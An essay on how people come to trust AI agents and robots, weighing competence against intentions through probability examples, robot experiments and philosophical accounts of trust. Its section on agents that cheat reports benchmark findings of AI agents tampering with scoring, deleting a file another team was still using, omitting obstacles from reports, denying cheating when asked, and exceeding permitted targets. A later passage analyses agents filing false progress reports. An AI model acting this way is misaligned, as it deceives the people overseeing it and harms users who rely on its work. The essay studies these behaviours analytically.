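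A working kettle will boil water when someone switches it on, so believing that it can and believing that it will hardly differ. A software agent with goals chooses its actions, so it may be able to do a task and still not do it, because another goal takes priority or because it gives up when the task becomes difficult. In the multi-agent systems that Castelfranchi and Falcone had in mind, an agent may also depend on other agents that work for somebody else. Someone who delegates to such an agent therefore needs a belief about its goals as well as its skill. The belief about its goals requires only that they affect what the agent does. Whether machines have intentions in the full sense that trust between people requires is a separate question.

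The booking agent example shows why we need to describe the task carefully. The agent can and will book an appointment, so the man is right to trust it to do that. He is wrong only if he trusts it to book the appointment that suits him best, which it can do but won't.

A simple calculation shows why competence cannot make up for bad intentions. Let *p* be the probability that an agent pursues its user's goal, and *c* the probability that it achieves whatever it pursues. Suppose that the user gains 1 if it achieves his goal and loses 4 if it achieves a conflicting one, and that a failed attempt costs him nothing. The expected value of using the agent is then:

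*c* × (*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 4)

If *p* is 0.9, this comes to 0.5*c*, and the user benefits from a more competent agent. If *p* is 0.7, it comes to −0.5*c*, so his expected loss is twice as large with an agent that always succeeds as with one that succeeds half the time. With these stakes, he should want a more competent agent only if he is more than 80 per cent sure that it is pursuing his goal.

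### Inferring intentions from conduct

People use several kinds of evidence to judge what a trustee is trying to do. Mayer and colleagues mention consistent past actions, a match between words and deeds, and reports from others. Lee and See describe people inferring how a machine operates from its performance, and then what its designers intended from how it operates. People also reason in the opposite direction, from a machine's purpose to how it will probably behave.

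An agent's intentions are hard to infer from its conduct because the same conduct fits many goals. Suppose a man has an agent book his clinic appointments, and he thinks it equally likely that the agent seeks the best appointment for him and that it seeks commission. Whenever the best clinic also pays the highest commission, both goals lead to the same booking, so the booking doesn't help him tell which one the agent has. After fifty such bookings, he should still give each goal a probability of 50 per cent.

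Suppose a user thinks an agent is equally likely to be seeking the best appointment or a commission, and the best clinic pays no commission. An agent that seeks the best appointment will book that clinic, say, 95 per cent of the time, and one that seeks commission only 5 per cent of the time. If the agent books it, the probability that it is working for the user rises from 50 to 95 per cent. The user therefore learns more about the agent's goal from one booking where the two goals favour different clinics than from any number where they favour the same one.

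Competence is easier to learn about, because each successful booking is some evidence of it. To learn about the agent's goal, the man has to recognise the cases of conflict. For that he must know which clinics the agent passed over and who pays whom, but he sees only the booking. Even a case of conflict may mislead him if the agent can tell when he is checking and behaves well only then.

A cautious agent can also look incompetent. A household robot that slows to a crawl when it carries soup past a child may be protecting the child, or its cameras may work poorly in clutter. Its owner would want to repair it only if the cameras were the problem. To find out, he could have it carry an empty tray past a chair. A cautious robot would speed up because nothing is at stake, while a robot with poor cameras would stay slow. Deliberate failure can be mistaken for incompetence too, as in Chen and colleagues'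 plan for a robot arm to drop bottles on purpose.

The same behaviour can fit different intentions, so people are easily influenced by what others tell them about a robot's intentions. Ning describes experiments in which Joseph Lyons and colleagues showed people videos of a security robot that let visitors into a building or kept them out. They varied the text about the robot's purpose. Some participants read that its designers had programmed it to protect the people inside, and others read that it looked out for threats to itself. Other versions stressed visitors' welfare or the robot's readiness to sacrifice itself. Ning concludes that such descriptions can change how benevolent a robot seems even when its behaviour stays the same.

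Viewers can reasonably use a description of the robot when the video doesn't make its intentions clear. But they then have to trust whoever wrote the description, and a manufacturer has an interest in describing its robot as kind. A robot that communicates its own objectives raises the same problem, since its user has to decide whether to believe it.

People have good reason to try to understand an agent's intentions. Lee and See cite research on close relationships in which trust based on understanding the other person's motives was less fragile than trust based only on reliable performance. Someone who understands why an agent acts as it does can make sense of an occasional failure. Lee and See also report that trust suffers particularly badly when a manager's actions contradict their stated intentions.

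### Three conversations with a sympathetic robot

Few experiments have tested how people come to believe that a robot has good intentions. Ning searched for studies since 2010 that varied a robot's benevolence and measured trust, and found six papers, which used only four experimental designs. *What's on your mind?* (Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2026) then examined how trust develops when people confide in a robot.

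Each of the study's 40 participants had three conversations of four to five minutes with Navel, a small social robot with an expressive face. In each one, the participant described a personal concern and drew a card from what appeared to be a divination deck. The robot explained the symbols on the card and asked how they might apply. With half of the participants, the robot showed facial expressions, used their names, remembered earlier topics and praised their "deep and courageous reflections". With the rest, it kept a neutral face and told them their reflections were noted.

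After each conversation, the researchers measured McAllister's two kinds of trust: cognitive trust, here a belief in the robot's competence and reliability, and affective trust, here a belief that it cares about the participant and is emotionally close. Both groups together gave these average ratings:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive trust | 4.36 | 4.55 | 4.48 |
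| Affective trust | 4.51 | 4.77 | 4.86 |

Cognitive trust did not change significantly over the three rounds (p = 0.093). Affective trust did, although the only significant difference between individual rounds was the rise from the first to the third. Ning and colleagues conclude that cognitive trust develops early and affective trust emerges gradually. Participants' written comments afterwards partly fit this conclusion. Thirteen said their cognitive trust had stayed about the same, and one had feared until the end of the first round that the robot would judge them.

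The ratings support a weaker conclusion. Affective trust started at least as high as cognitive trust, so it did not take time to appear. The researchers took no measurement before the first conversation, so the stable cognitive ratings may reflect either a quick judgement of the robot or an opinion that participants brought with them. They analysed the two kinds of trust separately and did not test whether affective trust rose significantly more than cognitive trust. Every participant saw the same cards in the same order, so the third card may simply have led to a better conversation. All three rounds took place within an hour, which is very little time for an emotional bond to form.

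Ning and colleagues also overstate the effect of the robot's manner in their abstract, where they write that social cues enhanced both kinds of trust. Their results clearly support this for affective trust, which averaged 5.07 with the warm robot and 4.36 with the neutral one (p = 0.009). Cognitive trust averaged 4.63 and 4.30 (p = 0.087). If the robot's manner made no difference to cognitive trust, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 9 times in 100, so the effect is unproven by the usual standard. They call it marginal in their results section.

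Their finding about time resembles two of Mayer and colleagues' propositions. Proposition 3 is that integrity affects trust most early in a relationship, before the trustor has much evidence of benevolence. Proposition 4 is that perceived benevolence affects trust more as the relationship develops. Mayer and colleagues reason that people can learn about a trustee's integrity from others, but have to deal with the trustee themselves to find out whether it wishes them well.

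The experiment does not test either proposition. Both concern how much a perceived quality affects trust, whereas Ning and colleagues measured how high each kind of trust was. Perceived benevolence could stay at the same level for a year while its effect on trust grew. To test Proposition 4, researchers would need to measure willingness to be vulnerable separately and check whether it depends more on perceived benevolence in later rounds. Proposition 3 is about integrity, which a questionnaire on competence and reliability covers only in part.

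Trust in machines may not develop in a fixed order. The operators in Muir and Moray's study had read what the automation was for, and they had faith in it before they could judge its performance. Lee and See compare this with temporary teams of people, who have to trust one another quickly.

The most important result for trust in intentions may be that the warm robot gained more affective trust even though its goals were the same. Both versions followed nearly the same script and gave the same interpretations of the cards. Participants who talked to the warm version were also more certain of their judgements about whether it cared (p = 0.015). Its friendly manner gave them little evidence either way, since a company could give the same manner to a robot that sold advertisers what people told it in confidence. Ning avoids calling the friendly behaviour "benevolence" for a related reason: designers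 can control a robot's behaviour but not how people interpret it.

### Competent agents that cheat

Users can learn something about an AI agent's integrity from others before they use it, as Mayer and colleagues suggest people do with a new coworker. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that an agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. Gray Swan reports the share of runs in which each agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

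The rates show that a model's competence is not enough to judge its integrity. Of the two models that lead Epoch AI's general index, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Claude Fable 5.2, according to InternetUA, in 4.1 per cent, about five times as often. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models also differed: Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. At the bottom of the ranking, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent.

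An average over scenarios can hide large differences between them. An agent that cheated in one in five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24, would also score 0.8 per cent. For a user whose work resembled that scenario, the agent would cheat far more often than the average suggests.

An agent that rarely cheats may still hand over unfinished work without explaining what went wrong. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

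Cheating also distorts measurements of competence, because success on a test is good evidence of competence only if the agent was trying to do the task it was set. Kouremetis's *Every Model Cheats* (2026) reports a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that a model may seem to have a capability when it has only exploited a weakness in the test.

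All these figures are imperfect measures of conduct. NIST, the US standards agency, presents its counts of cheating as detections by its current tool, which may miss cases, and not as absolute claims about any model. The figures also leave the motive open. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The agent may have wanted to complete the task and given no weight to the other team. It may also have failed to work out that the file was in use, which would be a lack of competence, or have believed that it had permission.

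Omitted obstacles are just as ambiguous. An agent that doesn't mention a missing file may be hiding a failure or may just write poor summaries. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, made such omissions much less common. This suggests that the omissions came more from the models' dispositions than from a lack of ability. But the models weren't necessarily concealing anything, since a model may leave out an obstacle it treats as too minor to mention.

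Asking the agent directly may not help. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in one set of AISI's tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked. A denial is further misconduct and makes it less likely that the cheating was an innocent misunderstanding, but a model may also give a false account because it is bad at describing its own actions.

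Kouremetis's study comes closer to separating misunderstanding from motive, because it compared different instructions. When the models received an explicit list of forbidden methods and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Unclear rules may therefore explain much of the original cheating. But the strict instructions also introduced a penalty, so some models may have cheated less to avoid failing. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under these instructions, which they could hardly have misunderstood.

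The rate of cheating may be all that matters to a user whose tasks closely resemble the tests. Motive becomes important when the situation changes. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Anthropic research published in August 2026 lends this some support. According to InternetUA, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. But a tendency to cheat can also disappear in a later model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI designed a test with hard or impossible tasks and without the usual safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48 per cent of cases and the later GPT-6 Astra in none.

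If an agent cheats because it misunderstands a rule, a clearer rule should stop it. If it cares only about the score, a new rule may just make it look for another method. In Kouremetis's study, the cheating that remained under stricter instructions shifted from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test. We would expect this from agents that were after the score, but an agent that read the rules too literally might do the same. To tell such agents apart, testers need cases in which their motives lead to different actions. They could run the storage task again with a clear notice that the other team needs its file, and with enough useless files to delete instead. An agent that had overlooked the other team would now leave that team's file alone, and so would one that cared only about finishing, because it could finish without deleting the file. If the testers then removed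 the useless files, only an agent that gave some weight to the other team, or to the notice, would report that it could not free the space.

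## Can a machine be trusted, or only relied on?

An agent that gave weight to the other team would have better goals than one that cared only about finishing. Many philosophers would still deny that anyone could trust it. Some of them, as *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports, think that talk of trusting machines is a category mistake, because genuine trust is something people can place only in other people. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

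1. To trust someone is to expect goodwill from them, or to expect them to honour a commitment. Someone we trust can therefore betray us, whereas something we merely rely on can only disappoint us.
2. Machines have neither goodwill nor commitments.
3. So we can rely on machines, but we cannot trust them.

Because reliance is a behaviour, Nickel (2011), in *Trust in Technological Systems*, contrasts trust with the judgement of reliability behind it.

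### Kant's walks

The premise about goodwill goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Baier noticed that people can keep relying on others after they stop trusting them. After someone has poisoned food in the local shop, customers may have to keep buying there. They may rely on other shoppers' fear of the new security guards, but they no longer trust those shoppers. In Baier's view, trust is reliance on another person's goodwill towards us, not just on their habits, their fear or motives unrelated to us.

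Immanuel Kant took his walk so regularly that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not walk for their sake. Baier therefore describes trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or lack of goodwill. Mayer and colleagues consider a broader danger, which includes honest failure.

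In 1996, Karen Jones added the further condition that the trustor expects the other person to be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. Jones concluded that nobody can trust machinery. An old car may be reliable, but it has no will, so it cannot be trustworthy.

Trust does not always depend on goodwill. Baier mentions soldiers who put out a white flag and trust their enemies not to fire, although the enemies may wish them nothing but harm. A swindler who asks an old woman for a loan relies on her kindness, yet we would hardly say that he trusts her. Katherine Hawley's 2014 account handles both cases better. She holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to honour it. The rules of war commit the enemy soldiers to hold their fire, but the old woman has made no commitment to the swindler. Kant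 made no commitment to be punctual either. Hawley also discusses a shelf that holds books. We rely on it but would not blame it for falling, because it never had a commitment to hold them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reliance without the *possibility* of betrayal is not trust. This does not imply that every failure of trust is a betrayal. A patient whose trusted surgeon makes an honest mistake will be disappointed, but may have no reason to feel betrayed. Nickel complains that philosophers have paid little attention to failures of this kind, which most resemble those of a machine.

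### Trust without goodwill

Some accounts of trust leave out goodwill. In Gambetta's, we trust someone if we think they are likely enough to help us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them. He was writing about people, but his definition is easy to extend to a robot that succeeds 95 times in 100. It also lets us easily compare how much we trust different people or machines.

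Defining trust as a probability makes it hard to say what is special about trust. Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk, thought it extremely probable that he would take it. By this definition they trusted him, unless setting a clock by someone doesn't count as cooperating with him. The definition also cannot explain why a friend who breaks a promise owes us an apology.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) rejects such "rational" accounts for this reason. Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which an employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour, but Ryan thinks it would be absurd to say that they trust him. A follower of Gambetta could fairly reply that the staff trust him to behave when he risks sanctions but not otherwise, so a probability that takes account of circumstances captures most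 of the difference. That probability still leaves out any complaint they might have about his motives.

Russell Hardin's account lies between Gambetta's and Baier's. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) summarises it as the view that a person who trusts believes the trustee's interests "encapsulate" her own. He has his own reasons to look after her interests, perhaps because he values their relationship or his reputation. This explains how someone can trust a mechanic who has no particular affection for her but wants her to come back. It also rules out trust in Kant, who wasn't thinking of his neighbours. The account's weakness is that the trust lasts only as long as the incentive. Applied to machines, it tends to direct attention to the manufacturer, since an ordinary software agent, unlike its maker, has no business to lose.

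Nickel's account of trust is designed to include machines. On this account, a person trusts a thing if she is willing to rely on it for something she values, and believes that it is worth relying on and that she is entitled to rely on it. She is entitled in the sense that the thing is *supposed* to work, usually because that is what it is for.

The main evidence that people trust machines, rather than only rely on them, is that they get angry with them. A student is furious with her computer when it fails to print the last chapter of her dissertation. If she had merely predicted that it would print the chapter, she ought to be puzzled and lower her estimate of the computer's reliability. She wouldn't be angry with a coin that landed tails when she had bet on heads, but she might be angry with a coin that a vending machine rejected.

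Anger at a machine doesn't prove that we hold it to a standard, since people also kick doors they have walked into. But it is plausible that we do, as well as making predictions about it. A defender of the original argument can accept this and still call the attitude reliance, because being entitled to a working car is different from expecting the car to be kind or keep its word. Nickel's account therefore allows for trust in machines by giving up the part of trust that Baier and Jones considered essential.

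### The case against trusting AI

In 2010 Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes asked whether the ordinary concept of trustworthiness could apply to technology. They thought the most promising candidates were intelligent systems that interact with users and large systems made up of people and machines. They concluded that a concept of trust that involves attributing motives does not straightforwardly fit either, and that any notion of trustworthy technology would have to differ significantly from the one we use for people.

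Ryan goes further about AI, arguing that it lacks the motives trust requires and cannot betray people. People can still be confident in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to it. Engineers may be able to program motivational states into it, but its decisions do not matter to it, because it feels nothing. It also cannot have commitments in the relevant sense, because a party that breaks a commitment must be a suitable target of blame, and an AI system is not.

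Ryan discusses a story by Herman Tavani about a future self-driving car with a robot chauffeur. Tavani needs to get his wife to hospital and orders the robot to drive through a red light, but it refuses. He feels let down, but admits it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, since its software left it no choice.

Ryan also has a practical objection. The European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI wanted the technology itself to be trustworthy, as well as the people and organisations behind it. Ryan fears this would let companies shift the blame for an accident onto a car's software. The danger is real, but it does not show that nobody can trust the software, because we can trust an employee and still hold her employer responsible for what she does at work.

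According to Wacquez and colleagues, sociologists would also require trust to be a mutual commitment, in which the trustor submits to the other's judgement and both sides can make demands on each other. It would be odd for a person to demand that a robot treat him as he deserves. Wacquez and colleagues suggest that robot researchers who think they study trust may be studying something else.

Some of these conditions are too strict even for people. Baier allows that we can trust people without their knowing it, as when we doze off on a train among strangers, so trust need not be mutual. Wacquez and colleagues also quote the philosopher Lars Hertzberg's view that we cannot trust someone while distrusting him in certain respects. That would rule out a manager trusting an employee with an analysis but not with a customer. The possibility of betrayal is the most defensible condition, and it also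 provides the strongest case against the idea that machines can be trusted.

Wacquez and colleagues propose a broader idea of trust, as an unreflective way of engaging with the world. Trust in robots would count, but so would most people's attitude to lifts, which Luhmann called confidence.

### A robot that seems to have a will

Mayer and colleagues limit their definition of trust to a trustee who is "perceived to act and react with volition toward the trustor". The trustee only has to seem to have a will, so a woman who believes her care robot makes its own decisions can trust it, whether or not it really does. Robots often give this impression. Hannibal notes that designers deliberately give them apparent agency, and that this led researchers to look beyond reliance to the kind of trust people have in one another.

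Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced. A child may trust her teddy bear to guard her at night, but the bear cannot deserve that trust. Ryan makes the same objection to Mark Coeckelbergh, who argues that we can have "quasi-trust" in artefacts that appear to us as social beings.

Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A psychologist who asks whether people trust robots wants to know about people's attitudes, even if those attitudes are mistaken. Nickel similarly points out that philosophers who believe that nobody has free will and that blame is never deserved don't deny that people blame one another. But the fact that a robot seems to have a will doesn't tell its owner whether she *should* trust it. The argument therefore shows at most that machines cannot merit the kind of trust that involves expecting goodwill, not that people cannot trust machines.

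The condition also excludes some people researchers would like to include. A passenger who sees his self-driving car as an appliance does not trust it under this definition, even if he is happy to sleep while it drives. Malle and Ullman's questionnaire at least lets him report this view by answering that a quality "does not fit" a robot.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

A person who crosses a bridge may be trusting the engineers who designed it and the officials who maintain it, rather than the bridge itself. If so, the bridge doesn't need a will, because those people have wills and make commitments. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical debate, calls this the reductive account. Ryan accepts that we can trust people and companies in this way. Buyers on eBay, for example, rely on its algorithms but trust the company to protect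 them from fraud.

This works well for the booking agent that favours clinics that pay commission. If the man found out, he could reasonably feel that the company had betrayed him.

Nickel objects that trust in a machine's makers does not fully explain our attitude to the machine. When a driver turns the key in a Honda, she relies on the ignition to fire, and no Honda employee fires it. Nickel holds that a person can trust something to do a task only if she, or someone she cares about, could rely on it to do that task. The driver does not rely on Honda's employees to fire the ignition, so she does not trust them to do it. She must therefore be trusting the car.

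She does trust the employees to have *built* an ignition that fires, but her attitude to the company can still differ from her attitude to the car. She may think Honda is honest and careful and still doubt this car, because it has stood in the rain all winter. The difference matters more with AI agents, since someone could trust OpenAI's intentions completely and still have reason to worry about agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

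In *Trust in engineering*, Nickel describes engineers as "standing behind" the things we rely on directly. This is a better description because it doesn't reduce our relationship to the engineers to our relationship to the things they make, or the reverse.

It is also unclear whether people can trust a company in the full sense. Bennett (2023) reports in *Trusting groups* that Hawley doubted whether the distinction between trust and reliance applies to groups. If Hawley was right, a user who trusts the company instead of the agent may have chosen something that cannot be trusted in the full sense. She could try to trust the individual engineers, but she has never met them, and perhaps none of them has made any commitment to her.

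### Goals, goodwill and commitments

An agent that pursues goals may already have enough of an intention to be trusted. Durán and Pozzi describe philosophers who think AI systems have a minimal form of agency and can bear commitments. An AI agent can accept a task in plain language, work around obstacles and report on the result. If a user tells the agent that her visa depends on a form, and the agent checks the form twice as a result, it has responded to being counted on, which looks a little like what Jones had in mind.

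The strongest answer is that an agent can have a goal without having goodwill. A chess program pursues checkmate without wishing anyone well. Even if an agent's goal is the user's welfare, Ryan would say that the user's welfare does not matter to the agent, because it feels nothing. Its second check of the user's form would show no more goodwill than a thermostat does when it turns on the heating for someone who is cold.

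If trust requires goodwill and goodwill requires feeling, a machine can be trusted only if it can feel. Hawley's account, which bases trust on commitments, is less of an obstacle, since commitments do not obviously require feelings. We hold companies to their contracts without supposing that they feel anything. But it has to make sense to hold the party to its commitment, and today's agents fall short of that condition. An agent that breaks its word has no money to compensate the user and usually no reputation of its own to lose, so the user has to complain to the company behind it.

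These shortcomings result partly from our legal and social arrangements. If a legal system gave agents assets and made them liable for their promises, it would be harder to deny that they had commitments, though Ryan would still ask whether they understood what they had promised. Ryan's paper covers only "narrow" AI, built for specific or limited tasks, and sets aside more general systems as speculative. Agents that can take on a wide range of tasks no longer fit that description neatly. But being able to do more tasks does not make an agent able to feel or to bear blame, so most of Ryan's argument still applies.

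### Trusting a model to keep a contract

Jacovi and colleagues propose an account of trust in AI that does not depend on goodwill. They adapt Hawley's idea of commitment into a "contract", an explicit or implicit understanding of what a model will do. They argue that trust in AI is always trust that the model will keep a particular contract, such as giving correct answers, protecting users' privacy or not discriminating by race.

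A person can trust a model to uphold one contract but not another. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash when they get long.

A model with a poor overall score can still fulfil a useful contract. Suppose a credit model correctly assesses 90 per cent of applicants in one group but only 10 per cent in another of the same size. Overall it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. But a loan officer who learns of this pattern can use its answers for the first group, and trust it under a contract limited to that group.

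Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy to a contract if it can maintain that contract. Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other, so they also ask what causes a person's trust. They call the trust warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. We could test this by changing what the model can do and seeing whether the person's trust changes too.

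Two doctors might each correctly estimate that a diagnostic program is 90 per cent accurate, one after comparing its diagnoses with biopsy results and the other because its screens are attractive. If an update cut its accuracy to 60 per cent, the first doctor would trust it less as biopsy results came in, while the second would trust it as much as before. Only the first doctor's trust is warranted, although both doctors' trust is perfectly calibrated today. Similarly, Barrow and Moore's players had no warrant for trusting robots with round eyes, because a change in the program that returned their money would not have affected how much they sent.

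Jacovi and colleagues mention that other researchers call warranted trust "calibrated", but the example of the two doctors shows why the terms should be kept separate. Similarly, *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) explains that philosophers would not call trust justified if a person trusts a system in the right way only by chance.

Distrust is also warranted when the model's inability to keep the contract causes it. Jacovi and colleagues consider warranted distrust desirable because it lets people use an imperfect model for what it does well and avoid it for the rest.

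They suggest a similar experiment, in which researchers would measure people's trust in a model, secretly make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. The size of the change in trust would indicate how far it was warranted. But the result would depend heavily on how much time and information people had. The officers of the Royal Majesty probably trusted their GPS receiver because of its good record, yet they did not notice when it lost its signal. A short experiment would have classed their trust as unwarranted, even if the receiver's real reliability had caused it.

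Warranted trust can arise in two ways. The first, *intrinsic* trust, comes from the model's reasoning. We might trust a model because we understand and approve of how it reaches its decisions, much as we might trust a doctor because she cites respectable studies. Understanding alone is not enough. A layman may follow every step of a simple decision tree for diagnosing tumours, but if he doesn't know what good reasoning about tumours looks like, he has no basis for approving of it.

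*Extrinsic* trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when we trust a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, results from real use or performance on a set of test cases. Someone who trusts a model for its test results is also trusting the test. The test cases must resemble those she will meet, and only models that can keep the contract must be able to pass. Agents that cheat on tests violate the second requirement.

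### Is it trust or well-founded reliance?

Jacovi and colleagues know Baier's distinction between trust and reliance, and they consider using "reliance" for the attitude they describe. They choose "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI and can feel betrayed when it fails. If people didn't attribute intentions to it, Jacovi and colleagues would call the attitude reliance. But they also state that AI has no real intent.

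Suppose a third doctor has seen the same biopsy results as the first and takes the same risks, but thinks of the program as a calculator. By Jacovi and colleagues' definitions, the first doctor trusts the program only if she attributes intentions to it, and the third merely relies on it. The only difference between the two doctors is a belief that Jacovi and colleagues consider false. That belief also has no bearing on whether the trust is warranted, which depends entirely on what the program can do. Their "warranted trust" is therefore best understood as well-founded reliance by someone who sees the machine as having intentions. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* similarly questions whether "trusting" AI means anything beyond relying on it.

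Their account is still useful, because a user needs to know which contract a model can fulfill and whether her confidence in it has the right cause, even if she calls that confidence reliance rather than trust. They also like the word "contract" because it implies an obligation on the developer, and the developer does have that obligation, though the model does not.

A more serious problem is that they define trustworthiness as capability. The booking agent can book the best appointment for its user but doesn't. Taken literally, their definition makes it trustworthy to a contract that it regularly breaks. They could reply that a developer's intentions affect which contracts a model can keep, so an agent built to seek commission is not really "capable" of serving the user. A clearer definition would require both that the model can keep the contract and that it will.

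### A shelf, a cup and a false report

Suppose a shelf collapses under a row of books, a household robot drops a cup, and an AI agent reports checking forty invoices when it checked only twenty-five. How we describe what went wrong depends on which conception of trust we use.

| What trust involves | The shelf | The robot | The agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goodwill | Disappointed reliance | Disappointed reliance | Disappointed reliance, unless the agent can care about the user |
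| Commitment | Disappointed reliance | Disappointed reliance | Broken trust, if the agent committed itself by accepting the task |
| Encapsulated interest | Disappointed reliance | Disappointed reliance | Broken trust, if the agent had reasons of its own to serve the user |
| Probability | Failed prediction | Failed prediction | Failed prediction |
| Entitlement | Broken trust | Broken trust | Broken trust |
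| Contract | Disappointed reliance | Broken trust, if the owner saw a risk and attributed intentions to the robot | Broken trust, on the same conditions |

The dropped cup is a poor test of whether machines can betray us, because a waiter who dropped a cup while trying to hold on to it would not have betrayed anyone either. The false report is a better test, since a manager would feel betrayed by an employee who wrote it.

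Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, offer a way to describe such a report. They hold that an act is dishonest towards someone insofar as it gives her objective reasons to distrust the other party to cooperate in what they are doing together. The other party need not be to blame, since dishonesty can be justified or excusable. A speaker can also be dishonest without saying anything false, by giving less information than the exchange requires. An agent that doesn't mention a missing file in its summary might be dishonest in this way.

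The report about the invoices gives the manager reasons to distrust the agent. But Nejati-Mehr and colleagues tie honesty to trust rather than mere reliance, and conclude that honesty applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons. If the agent is not such a system, its report was not dishonest, although the manager has the same reasons to be careful as she would with an employee. They add that AI systems' social roles are so poorly defined that it is often unclear which norms of honesty apply. For example, the manager may take "all forty checked" as a formal assurance, while the company that built the agent regards its summaries as rough drafts.

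Unlike a dropped cup, a false report corrupts the evidence the manager would use to judge the agent, whether or not the report counts as dishonest. Suppose the agent completes eight tasks out of ten but reports all ten as finished. In the simple Beta model, a manager who checks the work would put her trust at 9/12, or 0.75, while one who accepts the reports would put it at 11/12, or 0.92.

She therefore has good reason to be suspicious, which reveals a problem with restricting trust to people. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, points out that this restriction also limits our ability to *distrust* anything else. If the manager cannot distrust the agent, we can say only that she does not rely on it, which may be false, since she may keep giving it invoices while checking every report. Even if the agent cannot betray her, she needs to know whether it writes its reports to inform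 her or only to win her approval, because this affects how much of its work she has to check.

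## How people weigh competence and intentions when they delegate, and after a failure

A manager may suspect that an AI agent writes its reports to win her approval and still give it the next forty invoices to process, because it works fast and she has a deadline. Her decision depends on what she thinks of its skill and its aims. Only experiments can show how much weight people give to each.

### A drone with a taste for risk

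Xie and colleagues ran one of the most direct early tests, in which 400 people played an online game with a simulated drone. In the first task, the drone searched for targets at one of two locations with different weather and numbers of targets. Participants said which location they would choose and which they expected the drone to choose. They then either let the drone decide or gave up 3 points to choose the location themselves. After seeing the result, they rated the drone's capability, its willingness to take risks and their overall trust in it. They played five rounds, and high scorers had a chance to earn an extra $10.

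Each participant met one of four drones. The two skilled drones always succeeded in clear weather, and they succeeded 83 per cent of the time in rain and 66 per cent in a thunderstorm. The two weak drones succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or a thunderstorm. In each pair, one drone was bold and the other cautious.

To make the drones bold or cautious, Xie and colleagues used a formula from economics, in which a reward of *o* points has this value to the drone:

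(1 − e^(−*αo*)) / *α*

For the cautious drones, *α* was 0.8, which made each extra point worth less than the last. Five points were worth only about 1.8 times as much as one, so a cautious drone would prefer one certain point to a 50% chance of five. For the bold drones, *α* was −0.2, which made five points worth nearly eight times as much as one, so a bold drone would prefer even a 1 in 7 chance of five points to one certain point.

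On average, people noticed the differences in both skill and risk-taking. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the skilled drones at 0.52 for capability and the weak ones at 0.29, and the bold drones at 0.66 for risk-taking and the cautious ones at 0.42. But many misjudged the drone that was both weak and cautious. Xie and colleagues had told half the participants that they were playing with a robot and the other half that another player was steering the drone, although the same software made the choices for everyone. At the end, 22.5 per cent of those in the robot group who met the weak, cautious drone described it as highly capable and conservative. In the other group, 52.5 per cent made this mistake and only 25 per cent described the drone correctly. This drone tended to choose the safer location, so it succeeded more often than its skill alone would suggest, and choosing easy tasks in this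 way can make an agent seem competent.

The participants then faced two new tasks, without seeing the results. In a mapping task, the drone needed the same skill at taking photographs in bad weather, but it had to choose between covering a wide area and mapping a small one accurately. In a firefighting task, it needed a different skill but again had to choose between a safe option and a risky one.

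People's beliefs about the drone's capability and its risk-taking carried over separately from one task to another. Their ratings of capability changed by an average of 0.14 between searching and mapping, and by 0.17 between searching and firefighting. Their ratings of risk-taking changed by 0.22 between searching and mapping, and by 0.16 between searching and firefighting. Each belief therefore changed less when the new task called for the same quality. Both differences were statistically significant, though the one for capability is only 3 points on a 100-point scale. Soh and colleagues had already found that trust in a robot's competence carries over mainly to similar tasks. The drone study suggests that two tasks can need similar skills but bring out different priorities.

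### Trust ratings and decisions

Xie and colleagues used the 200 people who knew they were playing with a robot to estimate how the two beliefs relate to overall trust. Let *C* be the drone's perceived capability and *I* its perceived taste for risk, both from 0 to 1. Their model predicts:

trust = 0.21 + 0.42*C* + 0.18*I*

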